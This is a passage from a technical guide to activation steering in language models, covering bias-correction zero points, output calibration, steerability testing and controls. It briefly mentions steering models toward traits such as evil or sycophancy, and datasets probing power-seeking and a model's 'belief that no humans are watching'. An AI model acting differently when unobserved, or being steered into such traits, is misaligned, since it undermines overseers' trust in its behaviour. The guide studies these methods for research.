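With c = 0, the correction moves the first input from 2 above neutral to 3 below it. It also biases the neutral input and makes the third input's bias worse. Any error in c introduces the same bias into every output. Leaving c out of the formula is the same as setting it to 0.

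It may seem odd that neutral isn't at 0 when the reference was subtracted precisely to get rid of the common offset. But the subtraction removes the offset from v. The activation h of a later input still contains it, and unless the offset happens to be at right angles to v, it contributes to h·v. If n is the mean activation over neutral inputs, the right zero point is c = n·v, and the correction becomes

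h′ = h − ((h − n)·v)v

So setting c and recentring the activations on n before measuring them are the same operation. The difficulty is finding inputs that are neutral.

### Asking the model about nothing

An early approach was to use an input with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) worked with GPT-3's output probabilities rather than its activations. They gave it one negative and one positive film review, each labelled, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model should give each label 50% for "N/A", but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues compare this bias to a scale that needs zeroing.

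The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input. If GPT-3 rates a real review 60% positive, the positive score is 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, and the negative score is 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. In effect, the threshold for a positive answer moves from 50% to 61.8%.

This often raised accuracy a great deal. On AGNews, a task of sorting news articles by topic, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy without worked examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. Losses were mostly small, though on one task, extracting departure dates from flight requests, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 95.5%.

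Zhao and colleagues also compared several content-free inputs, which shows how neutral each of them was:

| Content-free input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| "N/A", a mask placeholder and the empty string, averaged | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| No calibration | 66.5% | 48.5% |

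Every choice of reference input worked better than applying no correction, but the gap between the best and the worst was about 10 points on film reviews and 9 on news topics. "abc" was among the better choices for reviews but the worst for news, so an input can be close to neutral for one task and not for another. Averaging three inputs did well on both tasks, probably because their peculiarities partly cancelled out.

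### When "N/A" means something

In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that the content-free input fails on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The two labels are "entailment" and "not entailment". The content-free version has "N/A" as both the question and the sentence. Because the two match, the model leans towards "entailment", and calibrating on that lean introduces a new bias. Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem in other tasks that compare two texts, such as judging paraphrases.

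Using random words from the task's own texts as the input didn't solve the problem. An input such as "that What old rubisco's the did Which?" is meaningless as a question, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model still detects accidental relations between the random words and the worked examples in the prompt.

"Batch Calibration: Rethinking Calibration for In-Context Learning and Prompt Engineering" uses real task inputs instead of content-free ones. It averages the model's score for each answer over a batch of unlabelled inputs, then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each individual input. With one worked example in the prompt, this method had the highest average accuracy of the calibration methods the paper compares, over 13 classification tasks on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

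The average over a batch is neutral only if the batch is balanced. If 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive, even a model that judges them perfectly will have a high average score for "Positive", and subtracting this average will move some lukewarm positive reviews to the negative side. A content-free input avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the batch. The two approaches fail in different circumstances, so an engineer who has both estimates can learn from a large disagreement between them.

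### Subtracting the prompt's own activation

*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) moves the correction from the output probabilities to the activations. It studies factual recall with fill-in-the-blank prompts. When the blank is the religion of an unspecified group, the older language model BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It still answers "Christian" when the group is "Albanians".

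Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the final-layer activation at the blank.
2. Replace the subject with a meaningless placeholder, run the model again and record the activation at the same position.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and convert the difference into scores for the possible answers.

After the subtraction, BERT-base answers "Muslim".

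This removes the prompt's whole activation, whereas the correction formula adjusts only the part along v. Xu and colleagues say the method has to use the final layer, because there is no nonlinear step between that layer and the scores. For the same reason, the method is very close to what Zhao and colleagues did. Subtracting final-layer activations subtracts the unnormalised scores, apart from any constant term in the output layer, and this gives the same ranking of answers as dividing their probabilities. The results are therefore further evidence about content-free inputs, but they don't show that subtracting a prompt-only activation works in the middle layers, where engineers usually steer.

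Xu and colleagues tested the method on 41 kinds of fact in benchmarks with different distributions of answers. WIKI-UNI is balanced, while LAMA repeats some answers far more often than others. These are the accuracies with handwritten prompts:

| Model | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after | LAMA before | LAMA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.0% | 24.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| BERT-large | 22.6% | 26.1% | 38.7% | 32.2% |
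| RoBERTa-large | 20.1% | 24.0% | 36.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 31.9% | 51.9% | 48.4% |

Xu and colleagues think accuracy dropped on LAMA because the correction removed right answers that had come from the prompt's bias. "Jazz" is the right answer to more than 70% of LAMA's questions about musical genre, so a prompt that favours "Jazz" will score well even if the model has no information about the musician. Most of the new errors were indeed on questions whose answers the prompt had favoured. When they removed such questions from LAMA, the correction improved accuracy, by up to 10.8 points with one set of prompts.

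That last test is less independent than it looks because it removes the questions on which the correction is most likely to do harm. The drop on LAMA can also be explained more simply. "Jazz" is the best guess for the genre of an unknown musician in that dataset, so the bias was useful there. The correction treats all answers as equally likely in advance, which is a fair standard for measuring knowledge but a poor one for a system whose users mostly ask about jazz musicians. An input can be neutral only with respect to some purpose, and choosing a placeholder doesn't determine that purpose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that masking the subject may not be the best way to estimate the bias.

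### A gender correction that didn't transfer

The clearest case of a misplaced zero point in steering comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They wanted a single direction from male to female, and a correction that would remove bias toward either one.

To find the gender vector, the researchers asked a model to name the gender described in sentences that ChatGPT had written with stereotyped vocabulary. They scored each sentence by subtracting the model's probability of male words from its probability of female words. Sentences scoring above 0.05 went into a female set, those below −0.05 into a male set and the rest into a neutral set. The researchers then subtracted the neutral set's mean activation from the activations in the other two sets and averaged each set, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores. Finally, they rescaled both averages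 to length 1 and took the difference.

The neutral sentences affect the direction only because of the rescaling. Without it, the neutral mean would appear in both averages and cancel, leaving only a weighted difference in means.

In the first version of the paper, the correction is

h′ = h + λ(h·v)v

with v at length 1 and λ = −1 for removing bias. This is the correction formula with c = 0. Cyberey and colleagues later rewrote it as h′ = h − (h·v)v + λv, in which λ has exactly the role of c, but they still set it to 0 for removing bias.

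Zero was still a reasonable choice for the sentences they started from. They chose the layer where the sign of the projection best matched the sign of the model's gender score on similar sentences, so 0 separated female from male most cleanly at that layer. Choosing the layer this way indirectly fitted the zero point to the original data.

On 1,600 new prompts from the same dataset, the correction worked well for most of the eight models. The bias score here is the root mean square of the gender scores, so 0 means no preference on any prompt:

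| Model | No correction | Ordinary difference in means | Direction using neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

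A low score is a slightly strange goal here, because Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicit gender words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. Many of the remaining sentences state the gender that the prompt asks for, so the model should show a strong preference. A score near 0 on these sentences means that the correction has stopped it from doing so. The formula removes all variation along v, whether it comes from a stereotype or a stated fact.

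Cyberey and colleagues then tested the direction for Qwen 1.8B on a different task, Winogenerated, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence about someone's occupation with a male, female or neutral pronoun. If the model gives "she" 50%, "he" 20% and "they" 30%, the bias score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The direction transferred well, since projections onto it correlated at 0.82 with the bias scores. But most of the projections were above 0, including many for sentences where the model preferred "he". The correction treated these sentences as leaning female, and Cyberey and colleagues report that it under-corrected the male bias.

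Going by the formula, the correction can push a male-leaning sentence further towards male, so "under-corrected" understates the error. Take neutral to be at 3 again and a male-leaning sentence at 1. The correction with λ = −1 moves the sentence to 0, and a stronger correction with λ = −1.5 moves it to −0.5, even further from neutral. Cyberey and colleagues tried λ = −1.5, and it neither reduced the bias nor fixed the misalignment. When a correction fails on only one side, it is worth checking the zero point before increasing the strength.

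They fixed the problem by subtracting the mean last-token activation over a third of the Winogenerated examples. With λ = −1.5, more sentences then had bias scores close to zero. With λ = −2, the plot of bias scores became a mirror image of the original, with male-leaning sentences now leaning female and vice versa. This is expected because, after recentring, the correction multiplies each input's distance from neutral by 1 + λ, which is −1 when λ = −2. The mirror image is therefore good evidence that the new zero point was roughly right.

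By the same algebra, λ = −1 should have worked best, because it multiplies every distance by 0, but Cyberey and colleagues describe recentred results only for λ = −1.5 and −2. They present these results for one small model, as scatter plots without a summary score, so the experiment shows that recentring helped but not by how much.

They also recentred in a second test, where they asked Qwen 1.8B what job a person with a given first name does in a given industry. After the correction, the gap between feminine and masculine names narrowed for most of the job titles where it had been largest, such as "nurse" and "software engineer". They did not compare this with a correction without recentring, so the test provides little evidence about the zero point. The conference version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), extends the method to racial bias.

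### Is the task average neutral?

Recentring on the new task's examples assumes that their mean is neutral, as does averaging over a batch in output calibration. Suppose neutral is at 3 and lower values lean male. If three quarters of the task's sentences are at 1 and the rest are at 5, their mean is 2. A correction with c = 2 then moves every sentence to 2, which still leans male. The spread of bias scores shrinks, which looks like success on a plot, but the shared part of the bias remains.

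A safer estimate uses the model's own outputs to find neutral. Cyberey and colleagues already sorted the original sentences this way, and the same can be done for the new task: keep the examples on which the model has almost no preference, and average their projections. If there are too few of these, the engineer can fit a straight line through all the examples,

bias score = k(h·v) + d

and set c = −d/k, the projection at which the line crosses zero. With k = 0.1 and d = −0.3, for instance, c is 3. Neither estimate needs human labels or a balanced set of examples, although the fitted line is unreliable if nearly all of them lean the same way. No published comparison of these estimates with the task mean seems to exist.

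A correlation can't reveal a misplaced zero point, because adding a constant to every projection doesn't change the correlation. With the ordinary difference in means, the correlation between projection and gender score on the original dataset was 0.88 for both Qwen 1.8B and OLMo 2 7B. Yet the correction reduced the bias score to 0.14 for Qwen and only to 0.47 for OLMo. A misplaced zero point could be part of the reason for this difference, and the correlation can't rule it out.

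Cyberey and colleagues measured the mean at the last token and applied the correction at every token. Part of the common offset depends on position, so a zero point measured at the last token may be wrong for the first few tokens. Correcting only at positions like the one where c was measured avoids this, but attention may then carry the bias forward from uncorrected tokens.

### FairSteer: a fixed shift with a switch

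FairSteer, a 2025 framework for reducing social bias, adds the same vector to every input it corrects, rather than moving each input to a chosen point. The vector is built from questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In one, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model must say which was the secretary. "The woman" is the biased answer and "Unknown" the unbiased one. The vector is the average difference between unbiased and biased prompts. FairSteer adds it at one layer, and only when a linear classifier detects biased activations.

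In the running example, say the average biased input is at 5 and the average unbiased one at 3, so the shift is −2:

| Projection before | Classifier's verdict | After FairSteer's shift | After the correction with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Biased | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Biased | 3 | 3 |
| 4.5 | Biased | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unbiased | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Unbiased | 2 | 3 |

The shift is the right size for the average biased input, too small for an extreme one and slightly too large for a mild one. In return, FairSteer leaves unbiased inputs unchanged, which preserves the differences among them. This matters because Im and Li found that adding a mean difference to inputs that already favour the right answer can make that answer less likely.

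Another advantage of the shift is that it doesn't depend on where neutral lies, because it comes from matched pairs, in which the common offset cancels. The linear classifier does depend on it, because it compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, which acts as a zero point. If a new task raises all the sums by the same amount, the classifier may flag every input as biased, and FairSteer would then steer every input, as an ordinary steering vector does. If the new task lowers the sums, FairSteer may never act. Its threshold therefore needs the same check on a new task as a correction vector's zero point.

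### When to estimate it again

The engineer needs a new zero point whenever the common offset may have changed along v. Changing the model or layer also requires a new direction. Changing the prompt template, readout position, language or type of text can move the zero point while leaving the direction usable, as happened between the ChatGPT sentences and Winogenerated. To check, the engineer can compare the average projection of near-neutral inputs from the old and new tasks. If the difference is small relative to the distance between biased and neutral inputs, the old zero point will do.

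Estimating c again takes few examples, because c is one number while a direction has thousands of entries. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as with references. If the projections of neutral inputs have a standard deviation of 2 and biased inputs are 2 away from neutral, 100 examples give a standard error of 0.2, a tenth of that distance, and 25 give 0.4. Cyberey and colleagues set aside a third of Winogenerated, which was probably more than they needed. The examples used to estimate c shouldn't also serve as test questions, since the correction has been fitted to them.

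The more serious drawback of recentring is that it weakens the claim an engineer can make. If a correction works on a new task only after recentring, only its direction has transferred. The engineer can then claim that the vector removes gender bias only on tasks for which some unlabelled examples are available. An honest report gives results with both the old and new zero points, so that readers can see how much of the effect came from the new task's data.

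The condition is hard to meet for a chat assistant, because one conversation may move from a cover letter to a bedtime story to a table of staff, and each may have its own zero point. Zhou and colleagues update their batch average as new inputs arrive, and an engineer could do the same with c. But a change of topic can shift a running average in the same way as a change in the bias itself. If users start asking mostly about occupations that the model associates with men, the zero point will drift towards male, and the correction will gradually stop removing the bias.

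## Testing the direction on inputs unlike the reference

A steering vector that works on the examples it was extracted from may have no effect on other inputs, or even the opposite effect. An average can hide both failures. If steering makes 60 out of 100 answers much more honest and the other 40 slightly less honest, the average still improves. A useful test therefore includes inputs that differ more and more from the extraction texts, and records the result for each input.

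### Steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed how common these failures are in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, mostly questions that a language model had written about an AI assistant's personality, opinions and attitudes, such as whether it wants more power. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. They computed each vector as a difference in mean activations at the answer token, then added it at the last token of the prompt, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat or layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

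Their measure starts from the model's preference between the two answers. Let m(α) be the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer, before the model converts scores into probabilities, with steering at strength α. Tan and colleagues compute m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability, s. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is

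s = (1/7) × the sum, over the seven strengths, of α × m(α)

A steerability of 2 means raising α by 1 moves the preference 2 points towards the behaviour. A negative value means raising α moves the preference away from the behaviour.

If a vector disturbs the model in the same way at α and −α, the two terms cancel and the slope s is zero. The loyalty vector in the Norwegian questionnaire study flattened the scores with either sign, so that flattening would not have raised its slope.

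The slope also has two weaknesses. First, it measures a shift in preference, which may be too small to change the answer. Moving m from −6 to −4 raises the probability of the behaviour's answer, relative to the other one, from 0.2% to 1.8%, so the model still almost always gives the other answer. Second, a dataset's steerability is the average of its inputs' steerabilities, so it can hide differences between them. A dataset score of 0.5 could come from inputs that all have a slope of 0.5, or from an even mix of inputs with slopes of 2 and −1.

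### Inputs that move the wrong way

Such mixtures turned out to be common. Tan and colleagues found inputs with negative steerability for every behaviour they evaluated, and these made up almost half of the inputs in several datasets. Braun and colleagues found that the share of such inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 of these behaviours.

Vectors unrelated to the behaviour move an average of 50% of inputs the wrong way, because reversing such a vector would be just as likely to help. When the share for a dataset is near 50%, the average effect may still be positive if the inputs that move the right way move further, but the vector is little better than chance at moving any one input the right way.

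The distributions had different shapes. Where steering worked well, as with willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, most inputs clustered around the median, although the spread was still wide. Where it worked badly, the inputs often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. To check whether they had steered the worst datasets at the wrong layer, Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers, and the layer they had used was still the best for almost all of these datasets.

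### The effect of the answer letter

Two clusters suggest that some feature divides the inputs. One such feature is simply whether the answer that shows the behaviour is option A or option B. In many datasets, the options are also "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these in the extraction data so that the vector wouldn't just represent the letter B. Steering still worked much better in some datasets when the behaviour's answer was B, and in others when it was A. It also generally tended to work better towards "Yes".

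A small calculation shows how this produces the two clusters. Suppose the vector moves every input 0.5 towards the behaviour and 1 towards the letter B:

- If the behaviour's answer is B, the steerability is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
- If the behaviour's answer is A, the steerability is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

On a test set where the behaviour's answer is A for half of the inputs and B for the other half, the average effect is 0.5. This is the vector's true effect on the behaviour, but half of the inputs move the wrong way. If the behaviour's answer were always B, the vector would seem three times as strong as it is. Reporting the A and B results separately reveals the problem, and half the difference between them estimates the effect of the answer letter.

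Calibrating the model's outputs, as in the previous section, can't fix this bias, because it shifts an answer's score by the same amount at every steering strength and leaves the slope unchanged. The option letter explains a large part of the variation in some datasets but leaves most of it unexplained in others. Free-form answers have no option letters, but they could have similar biases towards length or a particular opening phrase.

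### Changed prompts

For their second test, Tan and colleagues kept the questions and changed the text around them. One behaviour they tested was the belief that no humans are watching. The ordinary prompt is an instruction to be a helpful, honest and concise assistant. The changed prompts include a sentence stating that the model believes humans are watching it, or that it believes they are not. This sentence is either added to the user's message or replaces the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). They extracted vectors under one prompt, rescaled them to a common length so that longer vectors would have no advantage, and applied them under another prompt.

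Across the 40 datasets, the rank correlation between steerability under the original prompts and under the changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A behaviour that steers well in one setting therefore usually steers well in the other. But steering worked less well on average after the change, particularly for Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, because it would be 1 even if every steerability fell by half.

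For the loss itself, Tan and colleagues use relative steerability:

relative steerability = s of the transferred vector / s of a vector extracted under the new prompt

Both steerability values come from the new prompt's test questions. If the transferred vector has a steerability of 0.6 and the new vector 0.8, the transferred vector keeps 75% of the achievable effect. This ratio becomes meaningless when the new vector's steerability is close to zero, so cases where it was below 0.25 were excluded.

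Transfer tended to be worse when changing the prompt had a larger effect on the unsteered model's answers. The rank correlation was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues still consider this a problem, because engineers usually want a vector for cases where the model doesn't already show the behaviour.

Steerability was also similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 between Llama and Qwen on the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This may be because some behaviours are hard to represent as a direction in any model, but both models also saw the same questions, so a badly written dataset would lower both scores.

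All of these tests use two-option questions both before and after the change, so they measure a fairly mild form of transfer. A vector that passes them may still fail in open-ended conversation.

### Predicting success from the contrast pairs

An engineer would like to know before all this testing whether a vector has any chance of working. Braun and colleagues found two measures, both computed from the extraction data alone, that predict steerability across their 36 datasets. One is directional agreement. Write Δᵢ for the activation difference within pair i and v for the average of all N differences:

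agreement = (1/N) × the sum, over all pairs, of the cosine between Δᵢ and v

The agreement is 1 if the differences all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. When it is close to 0, the average v describes hardly any of the pairs.

Agreement is closely related to R, defined earlier as the length of a typical single difference divided by the length of v. When all the differences have the same length, agreement is exactly 1/R. The most steerable behaviours, with R of about 2, then have an agreement of about 0.5, and the least steerable, with R above 4, have an agreement below 0.25.

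The other measure is how well the target and reference activations separate along v. Let M be the midpoint between the two means. The position of an activation h on the line through the means is

k = 2(h − M)·v / |v|²

This puts the mean of the references at −1 and the mean of the targets at 1. The discriminability index d′ divides the distance between the means by the typical spread:

d′ = 2 / √((variance of k for targets + variance of k for references)/2)

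If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, d′ is 4 and only about 2% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% lies on the wrong side. Adding v shifts every reference activation by 2 on this scale. With the smaller standard deviation, this puts nearly all of them among the targets. With the larger one, it takes many activations that were already beyond the target mean and pushes them further past it.

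*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports statistically significant rank correlations between each measure and three results: the datasets' steerability ranking, the average effect on an input, and the share of inputs that move the wrong way. The lengths of the individual differences had a similar relative spread in good and bad datasets, so inconsistent directions seem to be the main problem with the unreliable vectors.

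A classifier that perfectly separates targets from references shows very little when activations have more dimensions than there are examples, though it may seem better evidence than a high d′. The thesis found perfect separation even for poorly steerable datasets, using linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread. But the thesis had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any division of 1,000 points, including a random one.

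A milder form of the same problem affects the other measures, because each pair shifts v towards its own difference. Even if the differences were unrelated and equal in length, the agreement would be about 1/√N for N pairs, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten. It is safer to extract v from one set of pairs and compute both measures on another.

Comparing agreement across prompt formats is also misleading, because repeating an instruction in every pair raised the agreement among the differences without clearly improving how well the vectors steered. An engineer can still use the measures to compare behaviours within one format.

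The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. It is also correlational, as the thesis acknowledges, so high agreement and good steering may both result from the model having a consistent direction for the behaviour. A low d′ is a good reason to rewrite the pairs or narrow the behaviour before going further, but a high d′ only justifies running the test.

### Why a prompt can succeed where a constant vector fails

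Steering may fail to produce a behaviour that the model easily produces when asked. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes the activations. They had the model write an answer under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, then ran it on that same answer with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations token by token. The reference for each token was therefore the same token in the same answer, without the instruction.

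The size of the difference varied greatly along the answer, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token. The difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from the behaviour, and close to zero at many other tokens.

Suppose that in a ten-token sentence the prompt adds 10 units at the one token where the model chooses between praise and criticism, and nothing at the other nine. A constant vector with the same total adds only 1 unit at each token. Raising it to 10 units per token matches the prompt at that one token but also adds 10 units at each of the other nine, which is likely to damage the text.

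To test whether this matters, Heyman and Vandeputte trained replacements that choose a strength for each token:

h′ = h + α × r(h) × z

Here z is a trained direction and r(h) is a number that a small trained function computes from the activation before steering. When r(h) is zero, the token's activation is unchanged. They compared several methods on three traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up), adjusting each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The table gives average trait scores out of 100. All the trained methods use the version that imitates the prompted activations.

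| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

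The second and third rows differ only in whether the strength varies, and varying it added 9 to 25 points. Training a constant vector instead of taking a difference in means added 14 to 29 points, so uneven strength accounts for only part of the gap between steering and prompting. The fourth row fits this explanation less well, because constant vectors at every layer beat the prompt on two of the three models even though they also add the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers partly redistribute a constant addition, so its effects come to resemble a prompt's uneven pattern. A constant vector is therefore a serious handicap when steering at one layer, but not necessarily when steering at every layer.

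Some instructions cannot be reproduced by varying the strength of a single direction. Methods trained to imitate prompting often failed to match it on formatting rules. A rule such as "write three sections" includes a number, which a single vector for "use several sections" cannot specify. Before blaming a reference, an engineer should check whether a prompt produces the behaviour and whether the behaviour depends on details that change from one input to the next.

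### A new reference for every input

If one vector doesn't suit every input, the engineer can compute a fresh one each time. Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*, compared this with a shared vector. They worked with four models that accept speech and wanted to improve their step-by-step reasoning on spoken questions. The target input is the question followed by a short cue to reason step by step, and the reference is the same question without the cue. They tried three versions:

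- a separate vector for each test question, from that question with and without the cue
- a shared vector, averaged over 100 competition mathematics problems read aloud by a speech synthesiser
- a shared vector, averaged over the same problems as text

They read all activations at the last token of the prompt. They chose the strength and the number of layers on a separate set of spoken arithmetic problems, then tested on four other benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

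| Model | Cue only | Vector per question | Shared, from speech | Shared, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 50.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 57.9% | 59.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 35.9% |

The average gain over the cue alone was 1.9 points with a separate vector for each question, 1.4 with the shared vector from speech and 2.5 with the shared vector from text. The separate vectors did best on only one model, even though each question's reference differs from its target only in the cue.

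The vectors made for each question were also more sensitive to steering strength. On Voxtral, they worked best at a low strength and quickly became harmful as it increased, while the shared vectors tolerated a wider range. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that vectors from more examples tolerate stronger steering, since averaging over 100 problems cancels much of the cue's effect that is specific to any one question. The shared vector also takes less compute, because it needs no extra runs of the model for each new question.

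The text version is an encouraging case of transfer. Its vector came from written competition problems but improved average accuracy on spoken questions, including science questions. It reached nearly its best performance with about ten problems, while the speech version kept improving up to about 40. However, the steering strength was set using spoken problems, so only the direction transferred without help from speech.

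The averages don't show some large losses in accuracy. On Audio Flamingo 3, the text vector raised accuracy on elementary mathematics from 30.4% to 42.9% but lowered it on college mathematics from 27.4% to 20.0%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the vectors made for each question lowered accuracy on college mathematics from 65.0% to 56.0%. Most differences between the three methods are only a point or two, too small to rank them.

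Building a separate reference for each input is practical only if the engineer can do so without knowing the answer. Ieong and colleagues can, because they only add or remove a cue. Fusion Steering, a 2025 method for improving factual answers, also computes a vector for each question, but it uses a text that contains the correct answer. Researchers can use such a vector to test whether steering can make a model state a fact, but in ordinary use, anyone who could build it would already know the answer.

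### Random vectors of equal length

A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. Suppose a correction vector lowers the share of answers that agree with a user's false claim from 60% to 40%. If random vectors of the same length lower it to 50% on average, half of the drop does not depend on the chosen direction. The model may have become less coherent and therefore less likely to agree with anything.

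This control uses a random vector whose entries are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The vector is rescaled to the length of the steering vector and added at the same layer, positions and strength. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the random vector has almost no component along the direction for the target behaviour. One random vector isn't enough, because its effect may be unusually large or small. If the steering vector is no different from 19 random ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

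Random vectors are a fairly weak control, since many of their components probably lie along directions that later layers barely use. A stronger control can be built from the contrast pairs themselves by swapping target and reference in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, averaging the differences and rescaling the result to the original vector's length. This control draws on the same kinds of topic, format and wording as the original vector, but the intended contrast largely cancels. If it steers nearly as well as the original, something in the pairs other than the intended behaviour is contributing to the steering.

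Equal length is the right basis for these controls but not for choosing between two steering methods, because one method may need a longer vector to produce the same effect. It is fairer to compare methods when they damage the output equally, as Heyman and Vandeputte did by matching coherence.

### A test protocol

The following procedure tests a vector extracted from familiar inputs on unfamiliar ones. Most importantly, the engineer fixes every setting before seeing the test results.

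1. Divide the material into three parts that share no questions or templates: one for extraction, one for tuning and one for testing. Tan and colleagues used 40%, 10% and 50%.
2. On the tuning part, try a range of strengths that includes zero and negative values. Choose the layer and the strength, with a limit on how much fluency may suffer, then leave both alone.
3. Test on the held-out inputs of the same kind.
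4. Keep those inputs but change the prompts. Reword them, replace the system message, add an instruction that opposes the behaviour, and swap the order of any answer options.
5. Test on a different task, such as free-form answers if the vector came from multiple-choice questions. For a correction vector, report results with the old zero point before any recentring.
6. At each stage, run the unsteered model, a plain prompt for the behaviour, the reversed vector and the random vectors on the same inputs.

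It helps to record the change due to steering for each input and to report the share that moved the wrong way alongside the average. If the true share is one third, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 test inputs and nearly 7 with 50. Breaking the results down by answer letter, topic and length requires no further runs and may show which kinds of input fail.

The engineer should measure fluency separately, because a judge that looks only for the behaviour may give a high score to a text that repeats one word. They should also test, at the chosen strength, abilities that the vector isn't supposed to affect, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work that found a modest loss on such tasks. If the vector is meant for a chat assistant, the engineer should also test it on ordinary requests where the behaviour is irrelevant,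 since those will make up most of its inputs.

The stage at which a vector fails suggests the cause. If it fails on held-out inputs of the same kind, there may be too few pairs, or the behaviour may lack a consistent direction. If it fails only once the prompts change, it may encode the wording of the extraction prompts. If it fails only on the new task, the likely cause is the format, the readout position or, for a correction, the zero point. If random vectors do almost as well at every stage, the apparent success probably came from the size of the intervention.

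## Finding non-neutral content in a reference

A steering vector can pass the tests in the previous section and still have an unintended effect that comes from its reference, such as making answers shorter, because those tests mainly measure the behaviour the engineer had in mind. These effects usually come from confounds, which are properties like topic or length that differ between target and reference along with the behaviour. Some checks for confounds take seconds and others require repeating the whole extraction, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first.

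### Reading the vector as words

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the steering vector. The engineer takes the dot product of the steering vector with the output vector of each token in the vocabulary, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

The uncentred story-genre vectors of Jorgensen and colleagues are an example of a bad result, because they all had the same top words. An engineer who had extracted only the fantasy vector might have thought that "enormous" and "immense" reflected epic fantasy. Comparing the top words of vectors for at least two unrelated targets helps to avoid this mistake, since words that appear in both lists can't be specific to either target.

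The lowest-scoring tokens are more informative about the reference, because subtracting the reference reverses its sign. If the reference is about football, football words should appear near the bottom of the list. Turner and colleagues extracted a "weddings" vector with a blank reference, and it passes a similar check because the words it made less likely had no obvious theme.

A vector can contain non-neutral content even when the logit lens shows no readable tokens. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks and found that the training had often, in effect, added one constant vector to the activations. For a model trained to make safe choices, the vector's top tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, along with "clarinet". The vectors from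 their other tasks had no readable tokens. In one of these tasks, the model had to work out which numerical function a code name stood for, and the vector worked when they added it in early layers. The logit lens skips the later layers, so it can't show how they process such a vector. Properties like length and format also may not correspond to particular words.

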